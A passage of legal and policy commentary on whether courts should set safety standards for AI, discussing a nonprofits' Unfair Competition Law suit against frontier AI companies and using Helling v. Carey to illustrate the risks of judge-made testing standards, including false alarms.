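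In a separate lawsuit, four nonprofits, including Public Citizen, are asking a court to go much further than California does. They are suing Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business under the same Unfair Competition Law. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) argues that no reliable method exists for controlling frontier systems. If that is right, better monitoring would not be enough, and the judge would have to consider whether the companies may continue this work at all. A court is poorly placed to make that decision for an entire industry. The case may end before then, because private plaintiffs under this law must show that they have lost money or property.

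Courts occasionally choose a test themselves. In *Helling v. Carey* (1974), a woman had lost much of her sight to glaucoma after years of visits to ophthalmologists who had not measured the pressure in her eyes. The doctors had followed their profession's custom of not routinely testing patients under 40, because only about one in 25,000 of them had the disease. Washington's Supreme Court still found the doctors negligent, because the test was cheap and harmless.

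The court did not properly consider false alarms. If the test wrongly flagged even 5% of healthy patients, doctors would have to follow up about 1,250 of them for every true case. A judge who had heard evidence about one disaster and testimony from two experts could make a similar mistake by setting ten attempts as the minimum for a hacking test. The ruling would also be hard to update when attackers changed their methods, because courts cannot revise a standard until somebody brings another case.
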